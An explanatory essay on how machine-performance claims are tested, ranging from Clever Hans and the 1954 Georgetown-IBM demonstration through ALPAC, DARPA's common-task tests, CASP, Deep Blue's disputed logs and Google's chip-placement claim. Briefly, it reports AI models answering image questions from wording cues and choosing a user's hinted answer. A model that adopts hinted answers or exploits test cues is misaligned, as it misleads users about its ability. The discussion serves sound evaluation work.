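The method works for other performers too. The investigator lists every route by which the answer could reach the performer, then closes one at a time and leaves everything else unchanged. Some trials must also leave the route open while the horse wears the blinkers, in case the blinkers themselves upset it. If the score drops, the investigator looks for the cue and tries sending a false one. A false cue that produces the matching wrong answer is better evidence that the performer relies on the cue than a drop in the score, which could have many causes.

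In tests of AI, the cue is often in the test material. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two programs that had excellent scores for recognising objects in photographs. They traced each decision back to the parts of the picture that had most influenced it. To recognise horses, one program relied mainly on a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag giving their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the program's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

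The other program, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. The scores alone could not have shown which program relied on the tag. But the network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of their pictures, a flaw that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its decisions by eye.

In a more recent study, *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of the time questions about images, but left out the images without telling the models. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal scores. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 61.5% with them. Random guessing among five options would get about 20%. The researchers also trained a small text-only model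 on chest X-ray questions. Without any X-rays, it beat the leading models and the average radiologist on questions it had not seen.

The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where a model that scores 70% with images could keep five-sevenths of that score by guessing at random. The MicroVQA result is stronger evidence because 44% is far above chance.

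Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4%. On another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, its score fell only from 76% to 67.1%. This method removes questions that a model guessed by luck as well as those with real cues. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49% of the questions even if the wording contained no cues. The researchers therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

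They also found that a common check is too weak. Benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the image was left out without comment, so designers who rely on this check will miss some of the cues. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a stricter check, in which designers train a text-only model on some of the test's questions and see how well it predicts the answers to the rest. Using this method to remove suspect questions from one benchmark cut a text-only model's score from 44.7 to 32.0.

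Users can also give the answer away, much as von Osten did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models on the same exam questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's stated opinion or a tick beside one option. For each model, it collected 150 questions on which the model chose the suggested answer at least 50 percentage points more often with the hint. It selected these questions for the size of the effect, so their number does not show how often hints work. The results do show that users who mention the answer they expect should not take the model's agreement as strong evidence of its ability.

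### What a blind test leaves open

Closing every route on the list still leaves open any route that nobody thought of. After von Osten died, a jeweller named Karl Krall took over Hans and trained other horses at Elberfeld, which seemed to calculate square and cube roots. According to Vezzani's *The Elberfeld Horses* (2013), Krall refused three requests from Pfungst to study the horses. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck reported what sounds like a proper blind test: alone with the horses, he drew three cards without looking, and the horses tapped the correct sum.

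In 1913 a Danish conjurer, Faustinus Edelberg, found that one of the horses, Muhamed, answered correctly only when the horse could perceive the groom, who was signalling with slight head movements, sometimes from outside the stable. Vezzani thinks this could explain Maeterlinck's result. However, the groom would have needed some way to see the cards. Krall stopped the investigation before Edelberg had finished.

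People can also disagree about whether a control has ruled out the right alternative explanation. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, gives an example from research on babies. A 2007 experiment found that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down, and its control trials seemed to rule out simpler explanations. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the "helping" scenes, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet was associated with the bouncing. The original team disputed this. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

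People can also conclude too much from a failed blind test. In December 1904 Stumpf wrote that the results supported the old view that animals, at least up to and including hoofed animals, cannot think in concepts. Pfungst's tests showed that Hans was not calculating his answers. They showed much less about what horses could learn, because von Osten had rewarded every correct answer however Hans arrived at it, so Hans could earn a carrot just by watching people. Similarly, a model that can answer a question from its wording may still be able to interpret the image when it has to. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images.

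In a blind test, the questioner does not know the answer and so cannot give it away, but the question and its answer may have been in the model's training data. An unsolved mathematical problem has no known answer to leak. People can still steer the model towards a solution, though, and disputes about credit for AI discoveries are often about how much those people contributed.

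## The 1954 translation demonstration and the turn to blind common tests

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English for reporters. The woman who punched the sentences onto cards knew no Russian, so she could not have supplied the answers as Clever Hans's questioners did. The program produced the translations without hidden human help, but the people who wrote it had also chosen the sentences.

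The idea for the 1954 demonstration came from Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University and had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left wanting to try an experiment instead of arguing about theory. His colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, wrote six rules and a dictionary of about 250 whole words, stems and endings. Peter Sheridan of IBM turned these into a program. Most of the sentences in the demonstration were short statements about chemistry, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil."

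Before Sheridan started programming, people who knew no Russian tested the rules by hand, using a set of cards. The test showed that the procedure did not depend on a linguist's judgement, but it could not show how well the rules would work on sentences that Garvin had not planned for.

### One sentence, word by word

Reporters particularly liked the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The historian Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, traces how the program produced it. Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. One code specified which rule to apply, and the others were flags that the program could check when applying the rules for neighbouring entries.

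| Russian | Choices in the dictionary | What the program found | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | No choice to make | magnitude |
| ugl-a | coal *or* angle; of *or* nothing | Flag 222 on the ending, so second meaning; no flag 23 before the ending, so "of" goes in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | No choice to make | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi-yem | relation *or* the relation; by *or* nothing | Flag 25 on the next word, so second meaning; no flag 23, so "by" goes in front | by the relation |
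| dlyin-i | length; of *or* nothing | No flag 23 | of length |
| dug-yi | arc; of *or* nothing | No flag 23 | of arc |
| k | to *or* for | Flag 221 on the next word, so first meaning | to |
| radyius-u | radius; to *or* nothing | Flag 23 on "k", so nothing | radius |

Some of this is reasonable linguistics. The ending "-u" would normally have produced a second "to", but the flag on "k" prevented it. The newspapers were most impressed by "ugl-", which they said could mean either coal or angle. But Russian has a separate word for each. The forms in question, "ugla" and "uglya", are spelled differently, and the program had to choose between them only because the dictionary had cut off the endings.

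Other entries fitted the chosen sentences much more tightly. The program put "the" before "relation" because an "of" phrase followed it. "Magnitude" and "length" were also followed by "of" phrases, but Garvin had given them no version with an article.

The verb "yavlyayetsya" is the clearest case. The program translated it as "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and as "constitutes" in "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions." It chose between them by checking a flag on the word just before the verb, which was different for "Vladimir" and "understanding". If someone had made Vladimir the subject of the second sentence, the rules would apparently have produced "Vladimir appears an important factor in decision of political questions." All the words were already in the dictionary, so a visitor could have asked for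 this swap and learned more from it than from 60 prepared successes.

The Russian sentences included no negatives, questions, or subordinate clauses. Hutchins (2004) concludes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns if Garvin had added words, but that he had made the codes for the other sentences specially for the demonstration.

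### The forecasts

The newspapers reported that the system had only 250 words and six rules. Dostert called it a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He also forecast that machines might be translating important subject areas in several languages within five years, perhaps three. He expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words.

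Under that forecast, the vocabulary grows by a factor of 80 and the rules by a factor of about 17. The demonstration did not support that ratio or any other, because Garvin had fitted the rules and the dictionary to sentences he already knew. As a dictionary grows, its words need more than two translations each, and every flag has to work with many more neighbouring words. To estimate how quickly the rules would multiply, someone would have had to test the system on new sentences and count the failures.

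Outsiders could not do this for themselves. Leonard Brandwood, a researcher in London, complained in 1956 that the team had published little about how the system worked. Garvin published 49 of the sentences and 137 of the dictionary entries in 1967, thirteen years after the demonstration. Rival researchers suspected that the computer had stored whole sentences. The rules show that it assembled them from parts, though with codes as specific as Vladimir's, this was sometimes little different from storing them whole.

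The demonstration succeeded in raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), working through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The new, much larger team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned the approach.

In 1961, at a conference in Teddington, England, a group led by a former Georgetown researcher showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* but refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins calls this a clear deception. It was worse than the 1954 demonstration, whose organisers had at least been open about how small their system was.

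### What ALPAC compared

By 1964 the government agencies paying for machine translation wanted advice on whether to continue. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that no one was likely to soon.

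The committee printed four systems' recent translations of a Russian article about space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, left many words in Russian and translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Below these samples, the committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system and invited readers to notice that the older translations were more readable.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw because it set general-purpose systems working on an unprepared article against a system built for a few known sentences. It can't show that the technology had got worse, and it is a poor measure of ten years' progress. But the committee did say that the early sentences were "simple, or selected, text" and called such results "deceptively encouraging", so the comparison is still a fair warning about demonstrations.

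The ALPAC report had better evidence in an appendix. John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, took six English translations of the same Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without being told where each one came from. Each student saw only one version of any sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A second group of 18 raters, who could read scientific Russian, put the translations in much the same order.

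The students knew that some translations came from machines and could presumably often guess which, but the gap is still large, and reading times showed the same pattern. In a separate study of physics texts, readers of unedited machine output read 21% more slowly than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

Human editing could improve the output but made machine translation too expensive. ALPAC estimated that translating 11 million Russian words by machine and editing the results would cost about $400,000. A government service that used freelance translators could do the job for about $240,000, at a quality the committee also rated "fair". There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

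Hutchins has other objections. Two of the four systems were still experimental, which the report did not mention. The committee considered only the US government's need to read Russian, not commercial needs or other languages. The report's widely quoted figure of $20 million spent on machine translation included other work, and the true sum may have been nearer $12–13 million. Of 22 translators who compared editing machine output with translating from scratch, eight found editing harder, eight easier and six about the same, but the main report stressed the complaints. These criticisms of the report's breadth and tone are fair, but they do not show that the systems of 1966 were any good, and Hutchins agrees that ALPAC was right to be sceptical.

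Substantial US government funding stopped for about twenty years. The decline had begun earlier, since Georgetown had received no money after 1963, and a few projects continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, could name only a few American institutions still in the field. ALPAC had not wanted to end all research on language and computers. Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, but he wanted the work done on a large scale because "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive.

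### From "an experience" to an experiment

In 1969 Pierce also attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, Liberman (2010) says the letter damaged speech recognition even more than ALPAC had damaged machine translation.

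Jelinek's group at IBM turned the work into an experiment by comparing competing methods on fixed sets of training and test material, using a score that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, extended the idea to competition between research groups. Liberman calls this the "common task method", and thinks DARPA adopted it at first mainly to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid what Pierce had called glamour and deceit.

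All the groups worked on the same task and received the same training material. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests. For a meeting in March 1987, the groups reported results on test sentences, including 90 from three live speakers, and the Bureau analysed the live-speaker results. For the next meeting, in October, the Bureau chose new test material and gave everyone the same scoring software.

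The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of how impressive the result is. The scorer counts the words the system got wrong, left out or added, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. If someone says "How many ships were in Galveston May third" and the system writes "How many ships are in Galveston May the third", the system has made two errors, one wrong word and one extra word. Eight words were spoken, so the error rate is 2/8, or 25%.

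This arrangement would have dealt with the main problem of 1954, because however closely Garvin fitted his rules to the training sentences, he would have been scored on others. Giving every group the same sentences also made failures harder to hide. The first tests still relied on some trust, because the groups ran their own systems and reported the results. In a stricter version, entrants hand over their system, and the referee runs it on data they never see.

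Many researchers disliked the frequent tests and said they felt like they were back in kindergarten. But according to Liberman, the tests made it easier for newcomers to join and gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress that justified stable funding for decades. DARPA later applied the method to machine translation and many other problems. By 2010, many small improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation usable for many purposes. Pierce had been right that the evidence was poor, but he seems to have been wrong that engineers needed to wait for a better science of language.

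### AlphaFold 2 and the unpublished proteins

Biologists adopted a similar test in 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and researchers had spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. They release only the sequences. Research groups usually have about three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

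The main score is the global distance test. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would get about 84. A prediction that scores above 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

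In 2020 the assessors scored predictions for about 90 protein domains, which are whole proteins or separately folding parts of them. AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest group of domains. In the assessors' overall ranking, which rewarded teams for doing much better than average on each target, AlphaFold 2 got 244 points and the runner-up got 91.

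The result was so good that some organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave DeepMind a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to solve for ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. His team then used AlphaFold 2's prediction to interpret their old X-ray data in about half an hour.

DeepMind had entered a CASP category that allowed human help, and its staff intervened on some targets. The test therefore showed what the team could do with its program, which is slightly different from what the program could do alone. In 2021 DeepMind published the method and the code, so other laboratories could run the program on their own proteins.

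### Narrow tasks, old questions and the wrong target

A blind test verifies claims only about the task it sets. CASP's main test in 2020 covered the shapes of single proteins, so it did not show that AlphaFold 2 could predict how a protein moves or how several proteins fit together. DARPA's early speech task was narrower still, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The examples in Jelinek's *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) are all questions and commands about naval matters, such as whether a ship has enough fuel to reach port. A low error rate on those is weak evidence of how a system would handle an ordinary telephone call.

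Test data also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks it. If 100 systems that each get 80% of sentences right in the long run take a 100-sentence test, and their errors are independent, the best score will probably be about 90% by luck alone. A team that submits 100 versions of one system and keeps the best has the same advantage. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. New questions in every round are the best protection, and CASP gets them from laboratories that were going to study the proteins anyway. Organisers who have to write or buy their questions are more tempted to reuse them, which is one source of current disputes over AI benchmarks.

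Even with new questions, entrants will work on whatever raises their score. A speech system that transcribes "were" as "are" in the question about Galveston makes one error in eight words. Transcribing "May third" as "May first" also counts as one error, but it gives the navy the wrong answer. A team trying to lower its word error rate has no reason to fix the second error before the first.

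## Deep Blue against Kasparov: what the logs could and could not settle

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against IBM's computer Deep Blue and lost by 3½ points to 2½. Each of his moves tested the computer with a new position, and he looked for positions it would play badly. Anyone could replay the games and judge how good the moves were. But nobody could tell from the moves whether the computer had chosen all of its own, and after the second game Kasparov began to doubt that it had.

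### What the rules allowed

IBM sponsored and hosted the match, and its own machine was one of the players. The company put up $1.1 million in prize money and staged the games on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building, while spectators watched on screens downstairs. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a machine with 512 special chess chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and IBM had prepared the new one in secret.

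The rules allowed a good deal of human involvement. A member of the team sat at the board and made the computer's moves, and the team could change the program between games. Fine's *Deep Blue wins in final game of match* contrasts these changes with the competitive chess that Kasparov wanted Deep Blue to enter, where the team would have had to leave the program unchanged throughout a match and let opponents see its earlier games.

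People handled draw offers too. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that the program would have refused a draw whenever it had an advantage. It could not recognize all the endings in which grandmasters know an advantage is not enough to win, so a pointless game could have lasted hours longer.

IBM therefore claimed only that nobody chose or changed Deep Blue's moves during a game, which is narrower than claiming it had no human help.

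### The 44th move of game 1

Kasparov won the first game. Deep Blue was losing near the end when it moved a rook for no obvious reason, and the game ended after Kasparov's reply. Campbell later told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the computer had been working on a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a completely different one at the last second. According to MacSurfer (2012), Campbell told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random.

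Silver argued that Kasparov mistook this move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence, and Boyd, of the University of Houston, repeats this theory. Kasparov's own words at the time count against it. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) quotes him as saying that he had expected the computer to make certain kinds of mistakes and "I was correct in Game 1." He was worried because the mistakes then stopped.

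They could have stopped for an innocent reason, since the team was free to fix bugs between games. But that freedom also meant an examiner could not assume that the same program played games 1 and 2.

### The bishop move and the missed draw

In game 2, on 4 May, Deep Blue gradually restricted Kasparov's pieces until most of them were stuck on his back two rows. By the 36th move it could have sent its queen into his position to win pawns, which, according to The Independent, would have given it a big advantage on either that move or the next. Chess programs had a reputation for grabbing material, but Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then placed a bishop in the centre of the board (Be4). The bishop move won nothing immediately but left Kasparov very little he could do.

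Kasparov resigned eight moves later. People analysing the game on the internet soon found that he could probably have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the opponent's king. Deep Blue's last move had allowed this.

Kasparov said that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move, and he could not see how the machine that played it could also miss what he considered a simple draw. A strong human player who chose the bishop move but did not step in when the draw was available would have explained both. When someone asked him after game 3 whether he suspected human intervention, he mentioned Diego Maradona's illegal goal against England in 1986, which Maradona had attributed to the hand of God.

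The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was how far ahead Deep Blue could look. It could look far enough to find the drawbacks of the queen raid, but the draw was a few half-moves too deep. Each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions to examine, so a few more can be out of reach even at 200 million positions a second. They also noted that Kasparov had missed the draw. A human helper might have missed it too, so Deep Blue's oversight was poor evidence for or against human help.

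Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, attributed the humanlike play throughout the game to a lesson from Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who trained the machine (*Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, Computer History Museum, 2005). Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to keep the file closed, line up pieces behind the pawn, and open it at the best moment. Hsu built a bonus for this into the new chips.

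The moves of game 2 fit this account. Deep Blue could have exchanged pawns on the edge of the board from about move 20, but it first lined up both rooks behind its pawn there and waited until move 36 to exchange. Kasparov based his idea of what computers could do on older programs that lacked this feature. Like Poe's abstract argument about the Turk, his suspicion depended on a belief about machines in general.

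### Who held the printouts

After game 5, on 10 May, Kasparov demanded that the arbiter seal the printed logs of Deep Blue's calculations so that he could examine them after the match, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*. IBM agreed the same day to place a copy with a neutral party. *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (Chandrasekaran, 1997) reported that the next evening, after winning the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. C.J. Tan, who led the IBM team, said that the computer had received no human assistance during the games and that parts of the logs might eventually appear in scientific journals.

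IBM soon dropped its refusal to share the game 2 log. Chabris wrote later that month that Kasparov's side had received it, but that Kasparov's spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. The official appeals committee concluded that nobody had cheated. IBM later put the logs on its website, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a June 2003 forum discussion of the game 2 log.

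IBM had a legitimate reason to keep the logs secret during the match, because they would have shown Kasparov how the machine judged positions. That reason ended with the last game, and it never justified keeping the logs from a neutral party, who could have held them without showing them to anyone.

### What a log entry contains

A chess program searches in rounds, looking a little further ahead each time. Its log typically records the depth of each round, the time taken, the best move found so far, a score and the moves predicted to follow. The entry below comes from *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a discussion on the TalkChess forum, and shows a later chess engine's search of the position before Deep Blue's 36th move in game 2.

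| Item | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 26 | The engine looked 26 half-moves ahead, and further in some lines |
| Positions | 6,379,248,338 | The number it examined |
| Best move | axb5 | Exchange the pawns, as Deep Blue did |
| Score | 80 | Deep Blue's side is ahead by the equivalent of 0.8 of a pawn |
| Expected line | axb5 axb5 Be4 … | Kasparov recaptures, then the bishop goes to the centre |

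Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue searched for about 15 minutes on the disputed decision, instead of its usual three. At first the queen move scored best, but it then "failed low", meaning that a deeper search gave it a worse score than expected. The queen would still win material, but Kasparov would get too much in return. The expected line of play changed many times before Deep Blue settled on the bishop move, which kept the gains without giving Kasparov that compensation.

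The long delay was normal behaviour for the program. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that Deep Blue extended its allotted time, up to a fixed limit, if things were going wrong when that time ran out. But 15 minutes was also long enough for someone to consult a grandmaster, so the delay alone does not favour either explanation. A record of the queen move's score falling during those minutes would be much better evidence that the program made the decision without human help.

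Accounts differ on which move was suspicious. Schaeffer and Plaat connect the long search with the bishop move, while *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, an article on Chess.com, says Kasparov's accusation began with the pawn exchange just before it. The time recorded for each move should show which move the long search was for. The log is less useful for explaining why the bishop move scored well, because each score combined thousands of features of the position into one number. Kasparov's spokesman may have been complaining partly about this.

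### How much a late log proves

IBM could have edited the logs before publishing them, or set up the position again after the game and run the computer until it chose the bishop move. Campbell said that Deep Blue was not entirely deterministic, so repeated runs could differ. There is no evidence that IBM did either, but the logs cannot rule them out because only IBM had held them before publication. The same problem applies to the transcripts that AI developers keep of their agents' work.

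Forging a log would have been hard. Spectators had seen the game clock on a live video feed, so the recorded times had to match it. The depths, scores and expected lines had to be consistent with one another and with the other games. These checks would probably catch a careless forgery, but not a log from a second run of the machine with the times adjusted.

Sealing the logs on 10 May would have helped only a little with game 2. A neutral party could have shown that nobody changed the file after that date, but IBM had already had it for six days. For game 5, which ended that day, a copy handed over immediately would have been much stronger evidence.

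### Running the position on other machines

At the closing press conference, Kasparov suggested another test. Seirawan reports in *1997 Rematch* that Kasparov wanted other machines to analyse the disputed positions, to see whether they gave the same answers.

Soon after the match, Kasparov wrote that no other program could yet judge the position correctly. Their failure was weak evidence of cheating, since they were much slower than Deep Blue. In 2005 Campbell said that modern computers, given enough time, reproduced practically every move Deep Blue had played. In the TalkChess entry, for example, a program chose the pawn exchange and then the bishop move.

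These results remove most of the reason for Kasparov's suspicion, because they show that a machine could choose the move without help, but they do not show that Deep Blue did so on 4 May 1997. A later engine runs different software and judges positions differently, so even if it had preferred the queen move, that would not have proved that a person had intervened.

Kasparov's view changed several times. Shortly after the match he praised game 2 as possibly "a revolution in computer science". In a 2005 interview with the *Harvard Business Review* he accused IBM of "a crime against science". According to Chess.com, he said in 2016 that, after much analysis of his play and the computer's, he took back his conclusions about the game.

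Kasparov was probably right to take back his accusations. Deep Blue had the speed and chess knowledge to find the bishop move, and the missed draw is the kind of error a limited search produces. But the best evidence for this came from computers built after the match.

### The retired machine and the missing rematch

Deep Blue never played another match. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company retired it to the Smithsonian. One of its two cabinets is there and the other is in the Computer History Museum in California, so nobody can now rerun game 2 on the original machine. It matters little to the dispute whether IBM first kept the machine working in a laboratory, because no outsider got to test it.

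People disagree about who refused the rematch, partly because there were two proposals. IBM turned down the first, which was for Deep Blue to play Kasparov again. Hsu then left the company. *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft* (Gasch, 1999) describes his search for private backers for a new chess machine that would run in an ordinary PC and might play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (Quah, 2000) reports that Hsu published an open letter in January 2000 saying Kasparov had effectively backed down from the match with the new machine.

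A rematch could have shown how strong Deep Blue was, though not who chose the bishop move. Six games are a small sample. If two equally good players draw half their games and each win a quarter, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match by at least one point. The 1997 result is therefore good evidence that Deep Blue could compete with the world champion, but weak evidence that it was better than him.

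Kasparov wanted at least ten games over 20 days, a sponsor other than IBM, and access to the machine's previous games. Games against other grandmasters would also have helped test Deep Blue's strength. Lev Alburt, a former US champion, offered to bet $10,000 that it would lose to Boris Gulko, who was not in the world's top 50, but that match never took place.

### Records that would have answered Kasparov

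An arbiter could have taken a sealed copy of the program before every game, along with its settings, its stored opening moves and a list of changes since the previous game. IBM could still have fixed bugs overnight. Today it could also publish a hash commitment, a short code that lets others check later that a file hasn't changed, without revealing the file's contents. The software alone would not have been enough, because the patterns Deep Blue recognised were built into its chips, so someone neutral would also have needed the right to use the machine after the match.

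The stored openings mattered in game 6, which Kasparov lost in 19 moves after Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn. He later said that machines did not make such sacrifices without calculating a concrete gain, and concluded that someone had stored the move beforehand. The rules allowed this. Hsu says the team had studied the position about two months earlier, but that Deep Blue's own evaluation also favoured the sacrifice. A sealed copy would have shown whether the move was already stored when the game began.

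IBM should have sent the log to the arbiter during play. Deep Blue was already printing its expected line as it calculated, so IBM could have sent the same output to a second printer in the arbiter's room. The arbiter would then have had the record of the search for the bishop move before Kasparov replied to it. In the forum post *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, sje is sure that neither side cheated but still says that IBM should have produced better-designed log files and given Kasparov recent sample games.

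Even a genuine live log might not have shown a person telling the program which move to play if it recorded only the program's calculations. To rule this out, the arbiter would have needed a record of everything typed into the machine, control over its outside connections, and an observer with the operators. The team had restarted the computer a couple of times after crashes during the 1996 match, so a ban on touching it would have been impractical. The observer could instead have noted when and why the team intervened each time, including for decisions about draws.

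After the match, the arbiter could have run the sealed game 2 program on the disputed position 60 times, at 15 minutes per run, for a total of 15 hours. If the program had often chosen the bishop move, Kasparov would have had little reason to suspect that a person had intervened. If it had never chosen the move, its true rate of choosing it under those conditions would probably have been below 5%, and IBM would have had to explain why the move was played in the match.

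## Google's chip-design claim and the difficulty of replication

In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, with results about as good as, or better than, those that take engineers months. Most of the code has been available to download since January 2022. Outsiders who ran it found that older methods usually did better, and Google's researchers replied that the outsiders had run it badly. For years nobody could tell who was right, because Google released its material late and in pieces.

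### Placing macros on a chip

A chip is divided into dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. A block may contain a few hundred macros (large components, mostly memory) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). An engineer decides where the macros go, and commercial software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. Long wires waste power and delay signals, and wires will not fit if too many cross the same area. Checking one layout properly can take up to 72 hours, so trial and error is slow.

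Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns to score better. Their program, which Google later named AlphaChip, puts macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler program adds the standard cells in clusters, and AlphaChip then gets a score for the whole layout. It needs tens of thousands of attempts, so the score has to be a quick estimate, known as the proxy cost:

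proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the busiest areas are with wires, and density measures how crowded they are with components. The weights λ and γ set how much each counts. A lower cost is better. The formula leaves out power and timing, but Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on the tendency of shorter wires to improve both.

Google first pre-trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, called TPUs. AlphaChip then took up to six hours to lay out each of five TPU blocks that were not used in pre-training. The "under six hours" figure therefore excludes pre-training time, which is reasonable for a company that will lay out many blocks but less so for someone with only one.

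### What AlphaChip beat

The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip with three alternatives, including the layouts that Google's engineers had produced for the previous TPU. On all five blocks, the most delayed signal in AlphaChip's layout was less late than in the engineers' layout. But the total lateness across all late signals was worse on three blocks. AlphaChip used less power on three blocks and less wire on three. The paper described its results as "superior or comparable", which is fair for figures like these, though five blocks is a small sample.

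Another baseline was RePlAce, an academic program that took less than an hour on one processor. Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts unusable on three of the five blocks.

Google's researchers also tried simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as the run goes on. After 18 hours, its layouts had on average 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, by the quick estimates. The paper did not give the final chip measurements for annealing.

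### Stronger baselines

A claim that one method beats another is only as good as the effort put into making the other method perform well. This is the elicitation problem again, but here the claimant has little reason to try hard. A second group at Google did make that effort, in an unpublished paper known as "Stronger Baselines". *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Igor Markov, 2024) gives the fullest account of that work.

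The 2021 annealing program could swap two macros, shift one to a neighbouring position or flip one. The second group added two more types of move, gave the program better starting layouts, and allowed both methods equal computing time. They tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from 2004. The improved program usually produced better layouts than AlphaChip, in less time.

Google declined to publish the paper. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, quote an internal committee's finding that the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions. They say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. They also say that Markov co-wrote the unpublished paper and did not disclose this in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software. The TPU blocks are secret, so an outsider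 can't tell which of the two groups ran AlphaChip properly.

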